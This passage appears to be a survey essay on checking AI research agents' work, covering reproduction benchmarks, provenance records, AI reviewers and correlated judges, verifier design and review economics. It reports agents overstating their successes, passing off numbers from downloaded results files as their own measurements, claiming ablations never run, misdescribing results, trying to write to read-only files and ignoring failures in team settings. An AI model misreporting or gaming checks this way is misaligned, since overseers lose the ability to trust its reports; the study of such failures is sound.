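*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025. Each paper was assigned one central result to reproduce, conditions for success and a limit on computing time. For most papers, the agent had to come within the paper's own margin of error, or within 5% if the paper gave none. Each of four agents tried every paper once. Another AI model graded the runs from their logs and output files, treating each agent's report as a set of unverified claims. It agreed fairly well with human graders about which runs had succeeded.

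| What the paper's authors had released | Papers | Best agent | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% | 23% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% | 22% |
| No code | 33 | 15% | 10% |

The agents claimed success in 128 of the 400 runs, while the grader found 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the grader found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the grader found 27.

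In nine runs, the agent measured one number but reported another that came with the paper's code. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 80%, and the agent's own run gives 70%. The agent then finds 79.5% in an old results file that was downloaded with the code, and reports that instead. A check that only looks for a file containing the number would accept this report. To catch the substitution, a grader has to find out which command produced the file and whether the agent ran it.

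*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for conference reviewers who try out the software behind a paper and award it a badge. Reviewers can count only output they produce by running the software as evidence, not files that came with it. They must also record every repair they make, and the software can't earn a badge for working if they had to change its algorithm or the way it measures results. An agent that followed the rubric chose the same badge as human judges in 70.6% of its reviews of 60 artifacts. Two human reviewers who tried a draft of the rubric on 24 artifacts initially agreed on the badge for only 54.2% of them.

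A more common failure in RECLAIM, found in 63 runs, was rebuilding part of a method without checking it against the paper. In one run, the agent's version of a standard method scored 54.2%, while the paper reported 61.4%. The gap was a sign that something was wrong, but the agent built the new method on top of its version and scored 40.8%, compared with the published 65.9%.

The success rates are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would perform, because the test excluded Claude, GPT and Gemini models due to cost. Nobody tried to reproduce the results by hand on the same computers. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these failures were due to the agent and how many to the paper.

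### What a rerun needs

Released code is often not enough for a rerun. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) recorded what 24 research systems make public. Twenty (83%) release code, but only nine (38%) release random seeds, execution traces or both. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, and a trace is a step-by-step record of a run. The sample is small, one person did most of the classification, and Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code still runs.

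A provenance record has to contain everything that could change the result. Several of the failures already described came from a single missing item:

| The record should contain | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| All the code, including helper files and changes to other people's code | Five AutoResearchClaw solutions needed files that were missing at the rerun |
| The exact data, and how the agent divided it for training and testing | The rerun tests the program on examples it learned from |
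| The exact trained model | In one AutoSOTA repository, the file that should have held the model was a web page |
| Software versions and hardware | Some RECLAIM runs failed because software wouldn't install on the available processors |
| Settings and random seeds | An AI Scientist-v2 program skipped its tuning because of one setting outside the code |
| Every command in order, with its raw output | Nobody can tell a measured number from a copied one |
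| One command that computes the reported number from a clean start | A reviewer has to guess which steps produced it |

The record should also include a hash of each file.

RECLAIM's run records cover much of this list. They include a command log, a transcript, the software versions, the changes to released code and a single scoring command. But the agents could edit the logs, and nothing would have detected the edits. A safer system would store the logs where the agents can't write, as study contracts require.

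Even with a complete record, an agent started again on the same task may make different choices and run different experiments. The record allows someone to rerun the final experiment, but the trace is the only evidence of how the agent arrived at it.

### When every link holds and the conclusion is wrong

A claim needs an explanation of why the result supports it, as well as a record of what ran. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which Sakana's AI Scientist was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. In its report, the agent still claimed "improved training efficiency" and cited the accuracy as evidence. The logs contained all the figures, yet outside evaluators spent hours working out what had gone wrong.

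A strict check of the word "efficiency" against the log would have caught that error. But every claim can pass such a check if the experiment is badly designed. Suppose an agent compares two email programs by testing the old one on 400 weekday emails and the new one on 400 weekend emails. The old program sorts 82% correctly and the new one 87%, so the agent reports that the new program does 5 percentage points better. The report describes the test accurately, the code matches the description, and both numbers are in the log.

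But suppose the two programs are equally good. Each sorts 95% of delivery questions correctly and 75% of everything else. Delivery questions make up 35% of weekday emails and 60% of weekend emails, so the expected scores are

weekdays: 0.35 × 95 + 0.65 × 75 = 82

weekends: 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 75 = 87.

The whole difference comes from the emails, because the agent tested the two programs on different ones. Chain-of-Evidence would accept both numbers, and ReAgent would find that the code matched the report and that the results reproduced. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a repository can be consistent with its report and still rest on a poor experimental design. Testing both programs on the same emails would fix the problem, but someone first has to notice that the agent didn't.

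## How reliable are AI systems as reviewers?

An AI reviewer might notice that the agent tested its two programs on different emails. If the agent mentions weekdays and weekends in its report, a reviewer could catch the mistake from the report alone. If the agent writes only "400 emails each", the reviewer would have to open the test files and check the dates. It could then run both programs on the same emails and find that they are equally good.

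A *text-only* reviewer sees only the agent's final report, so it cannot check what the agent actually did. An *evidence-gathering* reviewer can open files, run code and look things up, as ReAgent did with the AutoSOTA repositories. This takes longer, and the reviewer can still misread what it finds. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect agents to take over part of the reviewing, but say there are only early results on how much they can take over and how often they make mistakes.

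### The same papers reviewed three ways

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, and chose its own questions and experiments. The papers then went through three kinds of review:

1. **Manuscript only.** The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system, read each paper and scored it on the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.
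2. **Manuscript and files.** The same three agents reviewed every paper, including their own, with read-only access to the code and logs. They compared the reported results with the output files and looked up the references.
3. **People.** Two of the researchers examined each paper together, along with its files and the earlier reviews. They concentrated on whether the results and references were genuine.

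| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

(The last three rows come from the human review. "False" references include real papers with incorrect details.)

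Judging from the manuscripts alone, the reviewer rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which it scored at 5.42. After all three reviews, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

Access to the files may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers also changed and the second group may have been stricter. The differences between topics are better evidence that access mattered. The manuscript reviewer gave Codex and Kimi Code higher scores on topics that need graphics processors than on topics that don't. The agents with access to the files scored the other topics higher for all three authors, although the difference for Codex was tiny. Greater strictness across all topics would have lowered both groups of scores without reversing their order. Access to the files could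 explain the reversal, because experiments on graphics processors fail more often and a well-written paper can hide this.

The manuscript reviewer was also poor at judging human papers. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. The accepted papers scored only 0.25 points higher on average, compared with 1.52 points in the original human reviews. (The human gap is partly circular, since those scores helped decide which papers got in.) The system doesn't give a verdict, so the researchers read each of its reviews and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance. On that basis, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so of all the papers this reviewer would let in, the share that people had rejected would be

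(0.68 × 52) / (0.68 × 52 + 0.32 × 76) ≈ 59%.

The human papers didn't go through the second and third reviews, so we can't tell how far their scores would have fallen if someone had opened the files. The researchers also knew that agents had written the 117 papers. Their finding about mismatches doesn't depend much on personal judgment, though, because it comes from comparing numbers with the results files.

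A reviewer with access to the files can also repeat the work without being influenced by the report. In *MechEvalAgent* (2025), Bai, Holtzman and Tan describe a system for research on the inner workings of AI models, in which a new session of the same model tries to reproduce the experiment without seeing what the first session wrote. Their checks exposed an agent that claimed to have run ablations when its code showed otherwise. Another part of the system writes questions to test whether a finding generalizes, but the researchers acknowledge that these questions often miss the point.

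### Turning a task into checks

Giving a reviewer access to files doesn't tell it what to look for. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, published in November, divide the review among six AI roles and some ordinary code. The system works like this:

1. One model breaks the agent's account into separate claims and records which claims depend on which. Ordinary code links claims about what happened to the logged commands.
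2. Another model lists what the finished work must satisfy. It sees the task and some information about the starting state, but nothing that the agent did or wrote. The agent therefore can't shrink the goal to "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic attacks the list from both sides. It looks for a bad result that would meet every requirement, and for a good result that would break one.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a test, a second runs it, and a third reviews whether the test was adequate and the run faithful.
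5. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict, so no model can pass the work on its own authority.

The paper calls each requirement an *obligation*. For the email program, one obligation might be that the program starts on a clean machine, and another that it leaves the original emails unchanged. Each obligation specifies whether the agent's log is enough evidence or the verifier has to examine the delivered files, and whether the requirement is essential or only desirable.

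The verdict is one of five:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement holds, with conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every test that could run succeeded, but some could not run here |
| Unverified | A test or its review failed to finish, or the only evidence is the agent's log |
| Refuted | A conclusive test found that an essential requirement is broken |

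The verdict comes with the saved evidence, which the paper calls a *certificate*, so that someone who disagrees can repeat the tests.

In the first experiment, the verifier had to choose the best of five recorded runs on each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On 53 of the tasks, the choice made no difference because all five runs passed or all five failed. On the other 36, the verifier picked a passing run 30 times, compared with 24 for a text-only scorer using the same model. Most of that scorer's ratings fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so its choices depended on tiny differences.

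With 36 tasks, a difference of six could be partly luck. The counting rule may also have helped the new system, which got credit for a task if any of the runs tied for first place had passed. Ties are more common with five verdicts than with finely graded scores.

The six misses were of three kinds. On two tasks, the verifier accepted a failing run because it had checked the work against files the agent had left behind. On another two, it read an instruction too literally and rejected the only passing run. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive test.

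In the second experiment, an agent could submit claims to the verifier while it was still working, and got back any counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

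Altogether, 30 tasks were solved only with the verifier and 9 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand such experiments. The gain is therefore probably real, even though each benchmark is small and each task had one attempt per condition.

It is less clear that the checking itself caused the gain. The verifier made runs take about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks it sent the agent back to work up to three times if the agent tried to stop without a certificate. An agent given that much time without a verifier might also solve more tasks. Sun and colleagues list a comparison with equal computing budgets as future work.

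One of their cases shows what a verifier can find with extra time. The task was to write a fast program that finds an *eigenvector* of a small matrix, a direction in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The program passed the benchmark, but the verifier then tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the answer was wrong. Two of that matrix's entries were about −5.4 × 10²³. At that size, the numbers a computer can store are about 67 million apart, so a correction of less than 1 was lost to rounding and the program returned the wrong direction. The error didn't show up in the benchmark because its correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size.

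Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The agent did leave the faulty formula in place after one of its own stress tests failed, but the error looks more like an ordinary numerical bug that few users would encounter.

### Nine judges worth two votes

If one AI reviewer makes mistakes, a company could ask nine and go with the majority. This works well if the reviewers make different mistakes, but nine reviewers that tend to make the same ones may be little better than two.

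To see why, give a judge an error of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose that every judge's error has variance *s*², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The average error of *n* judges then has variance

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *k* independent judges, the variance would be *s*²/*k*. The two are equal when

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This *k* is the number of *effective votes*. If *r* = 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if *r* = 1, they are worth one. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

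*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes under a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. On a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses, Kohli found 2.0 effective votes.

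The table applies the formula to panels of different sizes. The middle row uses a correlation of 0.206, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured among ten open-weight judges.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 30 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (invented) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.206 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

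Lowering the correlation between judges helps far more than adding more of them. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.1 are more useful than a hundred with a correlation of 0.206.

Unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they would be if judges made errors independently. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would be right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Similarly, only one of 18 judges in the study-contract test flagged a missing results file.

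Shared errors also weaken a rule that two reviewers must both approve. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of bad programs. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same bad program 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.391, the rate is

0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.5%.

The second reviewer still more than halves the number of false acceptances, but doesn't cut it to a tenth.

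"Two effective votes" describes the variance of an average, not of a majority vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the same formula and adds that, for raw errors, it gives an exact ratio of variances only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. Kohli's panel nearly meets this condition, since its judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

Kohli also stresses that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel in the main test (71.8% against 72.0%) and better in another (84.2% against 77.7%). This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best until someone has checked the answers. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time in the main test, so a judge picked at random would be expected to score 4.5 percentage points below the panel.

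The test items probably also put the models at a disadvantage. Kohli chose a third of them from the items on which people disagreed most, where an "error" may just be a defensible minority view. None of the tasks involved reviewing research or code, so the correlation could be higher or lower for that work.

Using models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors but doesn't eliminate it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 in a pool of 13 judges, depending on the dataset, and estimates that even a panel of unlimited size would be worth only 1.4 to 2.0 independent votes. The highest correlation came from a dataset whose reference answers were written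 by an AI model.

Better ways of combining votes may recover some of the loss. Kohli tried two established methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. But both methods assume that, for a given correct answer, judges err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* instead accounts for which judges tend to vote together. If two judges nearly always make the same mistakes, their agreement should count as little more than one vote. Still, no method of combining votes can correct an error that every judge makes.

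Treating correlated votes as independent also makes results look more certain than they are. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the true variance of the average vote is 2.85 times the variance calculated by assuming independence, so the margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide.

### A reviewer from another company

Some developers already have one company's agent check another's work. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* tested this on 20 tasks, such as finding a bug or assessing the security of a real codebase. Codex answered half the tasks and Claude reviewed its answers. For the other half, they swapped roles. Another Claude model decided whether each review contained a *material* finding, meaning one that would substantially improve the answer.

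Eight of the pilot's 20 reviews produced material findings, a rate of 40% (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%). Codex made material findings in six of its ten reviews and Claude in two of ten, but the two sets of tasks were different and the order wasn't random, so this doesn't show that Codex is the better reviewer. The pilot shows that a second review can be useful, but not that it helps to use a different company's agent, because there was no comparison with a second agent from the same company.

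The more instructive results came from deliberately breaking the review software. This is called *fault injection*, and here it exposed ways in which a failed review could count as a completed one:

- The reviewer received only part of the answer, in one test just 1% of it, and replied that it had found no problems.
- Someone canceled the review while the software was shutting down the reviewer's process, and the software still recorded a clean finish.
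- The reviewer's program reported an error on exit, but had already written a properly formatted verdict.

The researchers found the third fault after they had begun a larger study. They hadn't recorded how each reviewer's program ended, so they couldn't tell which of the 25 reviews they had collected were affected. They set all 25 aside and started again. A company that counts reviews reporting no problems should therefore check that the reviewer received the whole answer and finished normally, because otherwise it will count failed reviews as favorable ones.

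The researchers also asked each reviewer to change files that it was only supposed to read. Claude had no tools for writing. Codex tried to write in all five trials, and every attempt failed. Because the reviewers were told to write, the test is weak evidence of how they normally behave, but it is a good reason to enforce read-only access in software instead of relying on a prompt.

### When nobody checks the whole

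Companies can also build reviewers into a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., November 2026) found that this often doesn't make up for a weakness of the team itself, which is that each agent looks after its own part.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge 500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. The researchers chose these goals so that no program could meet both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget was enough to treat only 14:

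(14 × 4,000 + 86 × 500) / 100 = 990 dollars.

A program that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half of the cases, and the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The team's program caught a smaller share of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 1 to 5 with two less capable models. On other tasks, the gap showed no clear trend with capability.

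The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything, but none of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A possible explanation from the transcripts is that agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program and see how many patients it missed, and when they did notice a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Part of this is just following instructions, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can also do damage.

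Teams did better when one programmer was the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. This clearly helped with three of the five models. Teams were most reliable when they also had a document, written by the manager before the work began, that set out what the system had to do to be safe. These teams performed about as safely as a single agent.

The task forced a choice between money and lives, which few reviews do, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to ordinary software. Srinivasan and colleagues also used only Anthropic models and never mixed models within a team. But the finding fits the earlier case of code that ran faster on its own but slower in the full model. Careful reviews of the individual parts don't amount to a review of the whole product, so at least one reviewer needs to run all of it.

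### Choosing between research proposals

In the reviews described so far, the reviewer could check a result against files, tests or known answers. A research proposal has no results yet, so the reviewer has to judge whether the work would be worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this for AI safety research.

For one test of AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

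The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals, where guessing would give 50%. Other human researchers agreed on an estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues calculated this estimate by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checking whether those scores favored the same proposal. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might be more generous, which would tend to lower the agreement. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

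The selection of pairs probably makes people look better than they are, because it keeps the cases they found clear. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, estimated agreement was only 53%. On proposals that hadn't been selected this way, people might have a much smaller lead over the models, because they would agree with each other less.

Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's 60% could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here, so skill at other tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgment of proposals. However, 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

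Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it, even though a proposal can answer a question well and still be unlikely to work.

An AI reviewer can match experts' preferences and still fail to recognize good research, because the experts could be wrong. Only carrying out the proposals would show which were better.

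### What a passed check says about quality

Although AI reviewers seem better at checking facts than at judging worth, Hullman (2026) objects to scoring research by the facts they can check. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* distinguishes two uses of automated checks. *Integrity filtering* checks whether a paper is what it claims to be: whether its references exist, whether it is plagiarized, and whether its code produces its numbers. *Epistemic filtering* uses signals such as successful replication to rank papers by scientific value.

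The case for integrity filters is that even a paper with good ideas has to pass them. Current AI systems are well suited to these checks, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. But passing is weak evidence of quality. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 5% of Codex's papers failed to match their files, but 41% had too few experiments and none was good enough for a leading conference.

Hullman argues that the signals used for epistemic filtering are much less reliable than their supporters assume:

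- **Replication.** A real effect can fail to show up again if the second study is too small, and a false one can appear every time if the same flaw recurs. The comparison of weekday and weekend emails would "replicate" every week.
- **Robustness.** An AI system can repeat an analysis in thousands of slightly different ways and count how often the result holds. But somebody chose which variations to include, so a result that holds in 80% of them doesn't have an 80% chance of being true.
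- **Preregistration.** Researchers can publish their analysis plan before they collect data, which helps readers tell predictions from afterthoughts. Rewarding only such studies would penalize exploration, which much of machine learning depends on.

If reviewers reward results that hold under every variation, fewer researchers will work on methods that do very well in some settings and badly in others. Hullman suggests that this preference might have discouraged early work on language models.

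Hullman doubts that it is enough to let the AI system raise flags and leave the decision to people, as is commonly suggested, because people tend to rely too much on the information a system gives them, especially when they are short of time. If the designers of a flag can't explain what it is evidence of, reviewers are unlikely to work it out themselves.

Others want journals and conferences to stop using AI-written reviews until tests show that authors can't game them. Hullman thinks that no reviewer based on measurable signals could meet that standard, and would rather designers state what each signal is evidence for, which decision it should affect and when it will mislead. In a worked example based on psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated helped to identify studies with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but didn't help to decide whether an effect went in the reported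 direction.

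## What should people review when they cannot review everything?

AI reviewers still leave much of the judgment to people, who have little time for it. A company can double its agents' output by renting more computers, but it can't double its number of experienced reviewers nearly as quickly. Tao argues that mathematics is seeing the same shift, with ideas now so easy to generate that the bottleneck is checking them (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*).

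### When a check costs more than the firm will pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this shortage into a model. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake would show itself, and *S* is the stock of human experience. A compiler finds an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment may take years to show. The delay counts as a cost because whoever signs off on the work is responsible for it the whole time.

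A firm gives a task to an agent if the agent costs less than a person, and pays for a check only if *c* is below its budget *B*. This divides tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Agent costs more than a person | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row, but not from right to left. Automation also reduces experience (*S*), because junior staff gain it by doing the routine work that agents take over. A firm can afford to check a task only if *t* < *BS*/*w*, so halving experience also halves the longest delay the firm can afford.

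The model predicts that firms will use unchecked work anyway, because others bear part of the harm. Suppose a check costs 200,000 dollars and prevents an expected 1 million dollars of harm. A firm liable for only a tenth of the harm saves 100,000 dollars by skipping the check. It would pay for the check if it were liable for more than a fifth of the harm, which is why Catalini and colleagues favor strict liability and compulsory insurance.

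These predictions depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The core model takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing as given. It also assumes that people gain experience only from routine work and simulated practice, so experts learn nothing from reviewing. Checks that a machine can do, such as unit tests, count as execution instead of verification, so the remaining checks are by definition hard to automate. The model also assumes that AI checkers share the agents' blind spots. This is plausible because AI judges make correlated errors, but the model doesn't measure how much the shared blind spots matter.

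### How peer review could collapse

In that model, the firm that uses the work has a reason to skip the check. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, ask how scarce checking affects the people who produce the work. They define verification pressure as

Λ = (number of claims × cost of a decisive check) / checking capacity.

If Λ is above 1, reviewers can check only a fraction *q* = 1/Λ of the claims and judge the rest by impressions, such as benchmark scores or polished writing. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

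*ρ* = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² *r*),

where *r* is the variance of the errors in those impressions, divided by the variance of the papers' true value.

Suppose a conference can properly check 500 papers and receives 1,000, and *r* = 1. Then *q* is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.89. If submissions rise to 10,000, *q* falls to 0.05 and *ρ* to 0.72. In the formula, every score is a blend of a check and an impression. If reviewers instead fully check a random half of the papers, as the paper's wording implies, (1 − *q*) should not be squared, and *ρ* for 1,000 submissions is 0.82 instead of 0.89.

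Authors divide their effort between careful work and polish. They stop doing careful work when (1 − *q*)*γ* is at least as large as the return on the first bit of careful work, where *γ* is the return on polish. If *γ* is 1.2 times that return, they stop when (1 − *q*) × 1.2 reaches 1. With 1,000 submissions, 1 − *q* is 0.5 and the product is 0.6, so authors still do some careful work. With 10,000, 1 − *q* is 0.95 and the product is 1.14, so they stop. Scores can still track quality fairly well at that point, so You and colleagues regard a conference's prestige as a lagging indicator.

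The model has no penalty for failing a check, and the authors in it don't care about the truth for its own sake. Adding a penalty or a concern for truth would delay the collapse. You et al. want AI systems to carry out checks, such as comparing a paper with its code, instead of predicting the scores that people would give.

### What people review now

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts the recorded reviews of code changes in open-source projects. The last two columns cover only projects with changes from both agents and people.

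| | Agents' changes, all projects | Agents' changes, mixed projects | People's changes, mixed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the mixed projects, people reviewed about 30% of the changes, whether an agent or a person had written them. So although 84% of the changes in the first column had no recorded review by a person, this may not mean that people neglect agents' code in particular.

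About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's changes. Excluding these instructions and other automated commands, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change. These counts still include remarks like "thanks". Some people may have read the code without commenting, and the data don't show how many of the unreviewed changes were ever used.

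Projects seem to choose which kinds of agents' changes to merge without review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests skipped review, compared with 41% of their code reorganizations and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. Bug fixes probably carry more immediate risk, but skipping review of tests is questionable, because a bad test will wrongly pass later changes. The data are observational, and the share of agents' changes that skipped review fell over the period.

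Projects don't always accept agents' changes more readily than people's. Qi and colleagues found that, among changes nobody else had approved, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's, mostly because people merged their own. In one project, maintainers merged a deletion submitted under a person's name, but the same deletion stalled under a bot's. Account names can also mislead anyone counting human reviews. One comment from a project member's account opened with a statement that a crew of AI agents had written it.

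Reviewing agents' code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

An approval doesn't prove that anyone checked the work. Jarmak argues that shallow approval is often a rational choice, since clicking "approve" takes a second and tracing every change takes an hour. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which Jarmak cites, people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or mistakes cost more. The payment company Stripe has people review the more than 1,300 changes its agents produce each week, but that figure doesn't show how closely anyone reads them. Careful reading matters because, in the study described earlier, maintainers would have refused about half of the agents' changes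 that passed their tests.

### The same verifier in two settings

Automatic checks can reduce how much people have to review, but the reliability of a passed check depends on how many of the outputs were bad to begin with. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are bad, it accepts 20 bad outputs and 760 good ones, so 2.6% of the accepted outputs are bad. If 600 of the 1,000 are bad, it accepts 60 bad outputs and 380 good ones, so 13.6% of the accepted outputs are bad.

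In general, if a share *b* of submissions is bad, the bad share of accepted outputs is

0.10*b* / (0.10*b* + 0.95(1 − *b*)).

| Bad submissions | Bad share of accepted outputs | Good share of rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 51.4% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 48.6% | 0.6% |

A company that tests a verifier on easy tasks and then gives its agents harder ones will therefore accept more bad work, even if the verifier is as good as before. The verifier may also get worse if the agents learn to exploit it. The last column shows that a second look at rejected work is most useful when few submissions are bad, because about half of the rejected outputs are then good. When most submissions are bad, hardly any of the rejected outputs are good.

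### When to release without review

A company can decide whether to review an output by comparing the loss that a review would prevent with what the review would cost. Let

- *p* be the probability that the output is bad, given that it passed the automatic checks;
- *d* be the share of bad outputs that a reviewer would catch;
- *L* be the loss from using a bad output;
- *C* be the cost of the review;
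- *D* be the value of using the output now instead of after the review.

A review prevents an expected loss of *pdL* and costs *C* + *D*, so the company should release the output without review if

*pdL* < *C* + *D*.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad outputs, a review costs 150 dollars, and the delay costs another 50. With the verifier above, if 20% of submissions are bad, the company should skip the review when a bad output would cost less than about 9,750 dollars. If 60% are bad, the limit falls to about 1,830 dollars. These limits don't account for good outputs that the reviewer would wrongly reject.

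If the reviewers' time is fixed, the company should start with the outputs where an hour of review prevents the largest loss. In this invented list, the reviewer again catches 80% of bad outputs, and delay costs nothing:

| Output | Chance it is bad | Loss if bad | Hours to review | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 5% | $100,000 | 4 | $1,000 |
| Database change | 10% | $50,000 | 8 | $500 |
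| Sales report | 30% | $1,000 | 1 | $240 |
| Help page | 20% | $100 | ¼ | $64 |

A team with 12 hours should check the payment code and the database change, although the sales report is the most likely to be wrong.

The rule is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. *L* should include harm to customers and strangers, which the company may prefer to leave out. Average losses are also a poor guide when a single error could ruin the company or kill someone. Sometimes reducing *L* is cheaper than reviewing. For example, a backup lets staff undo the database change.

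### An AI filter ahead of the experts

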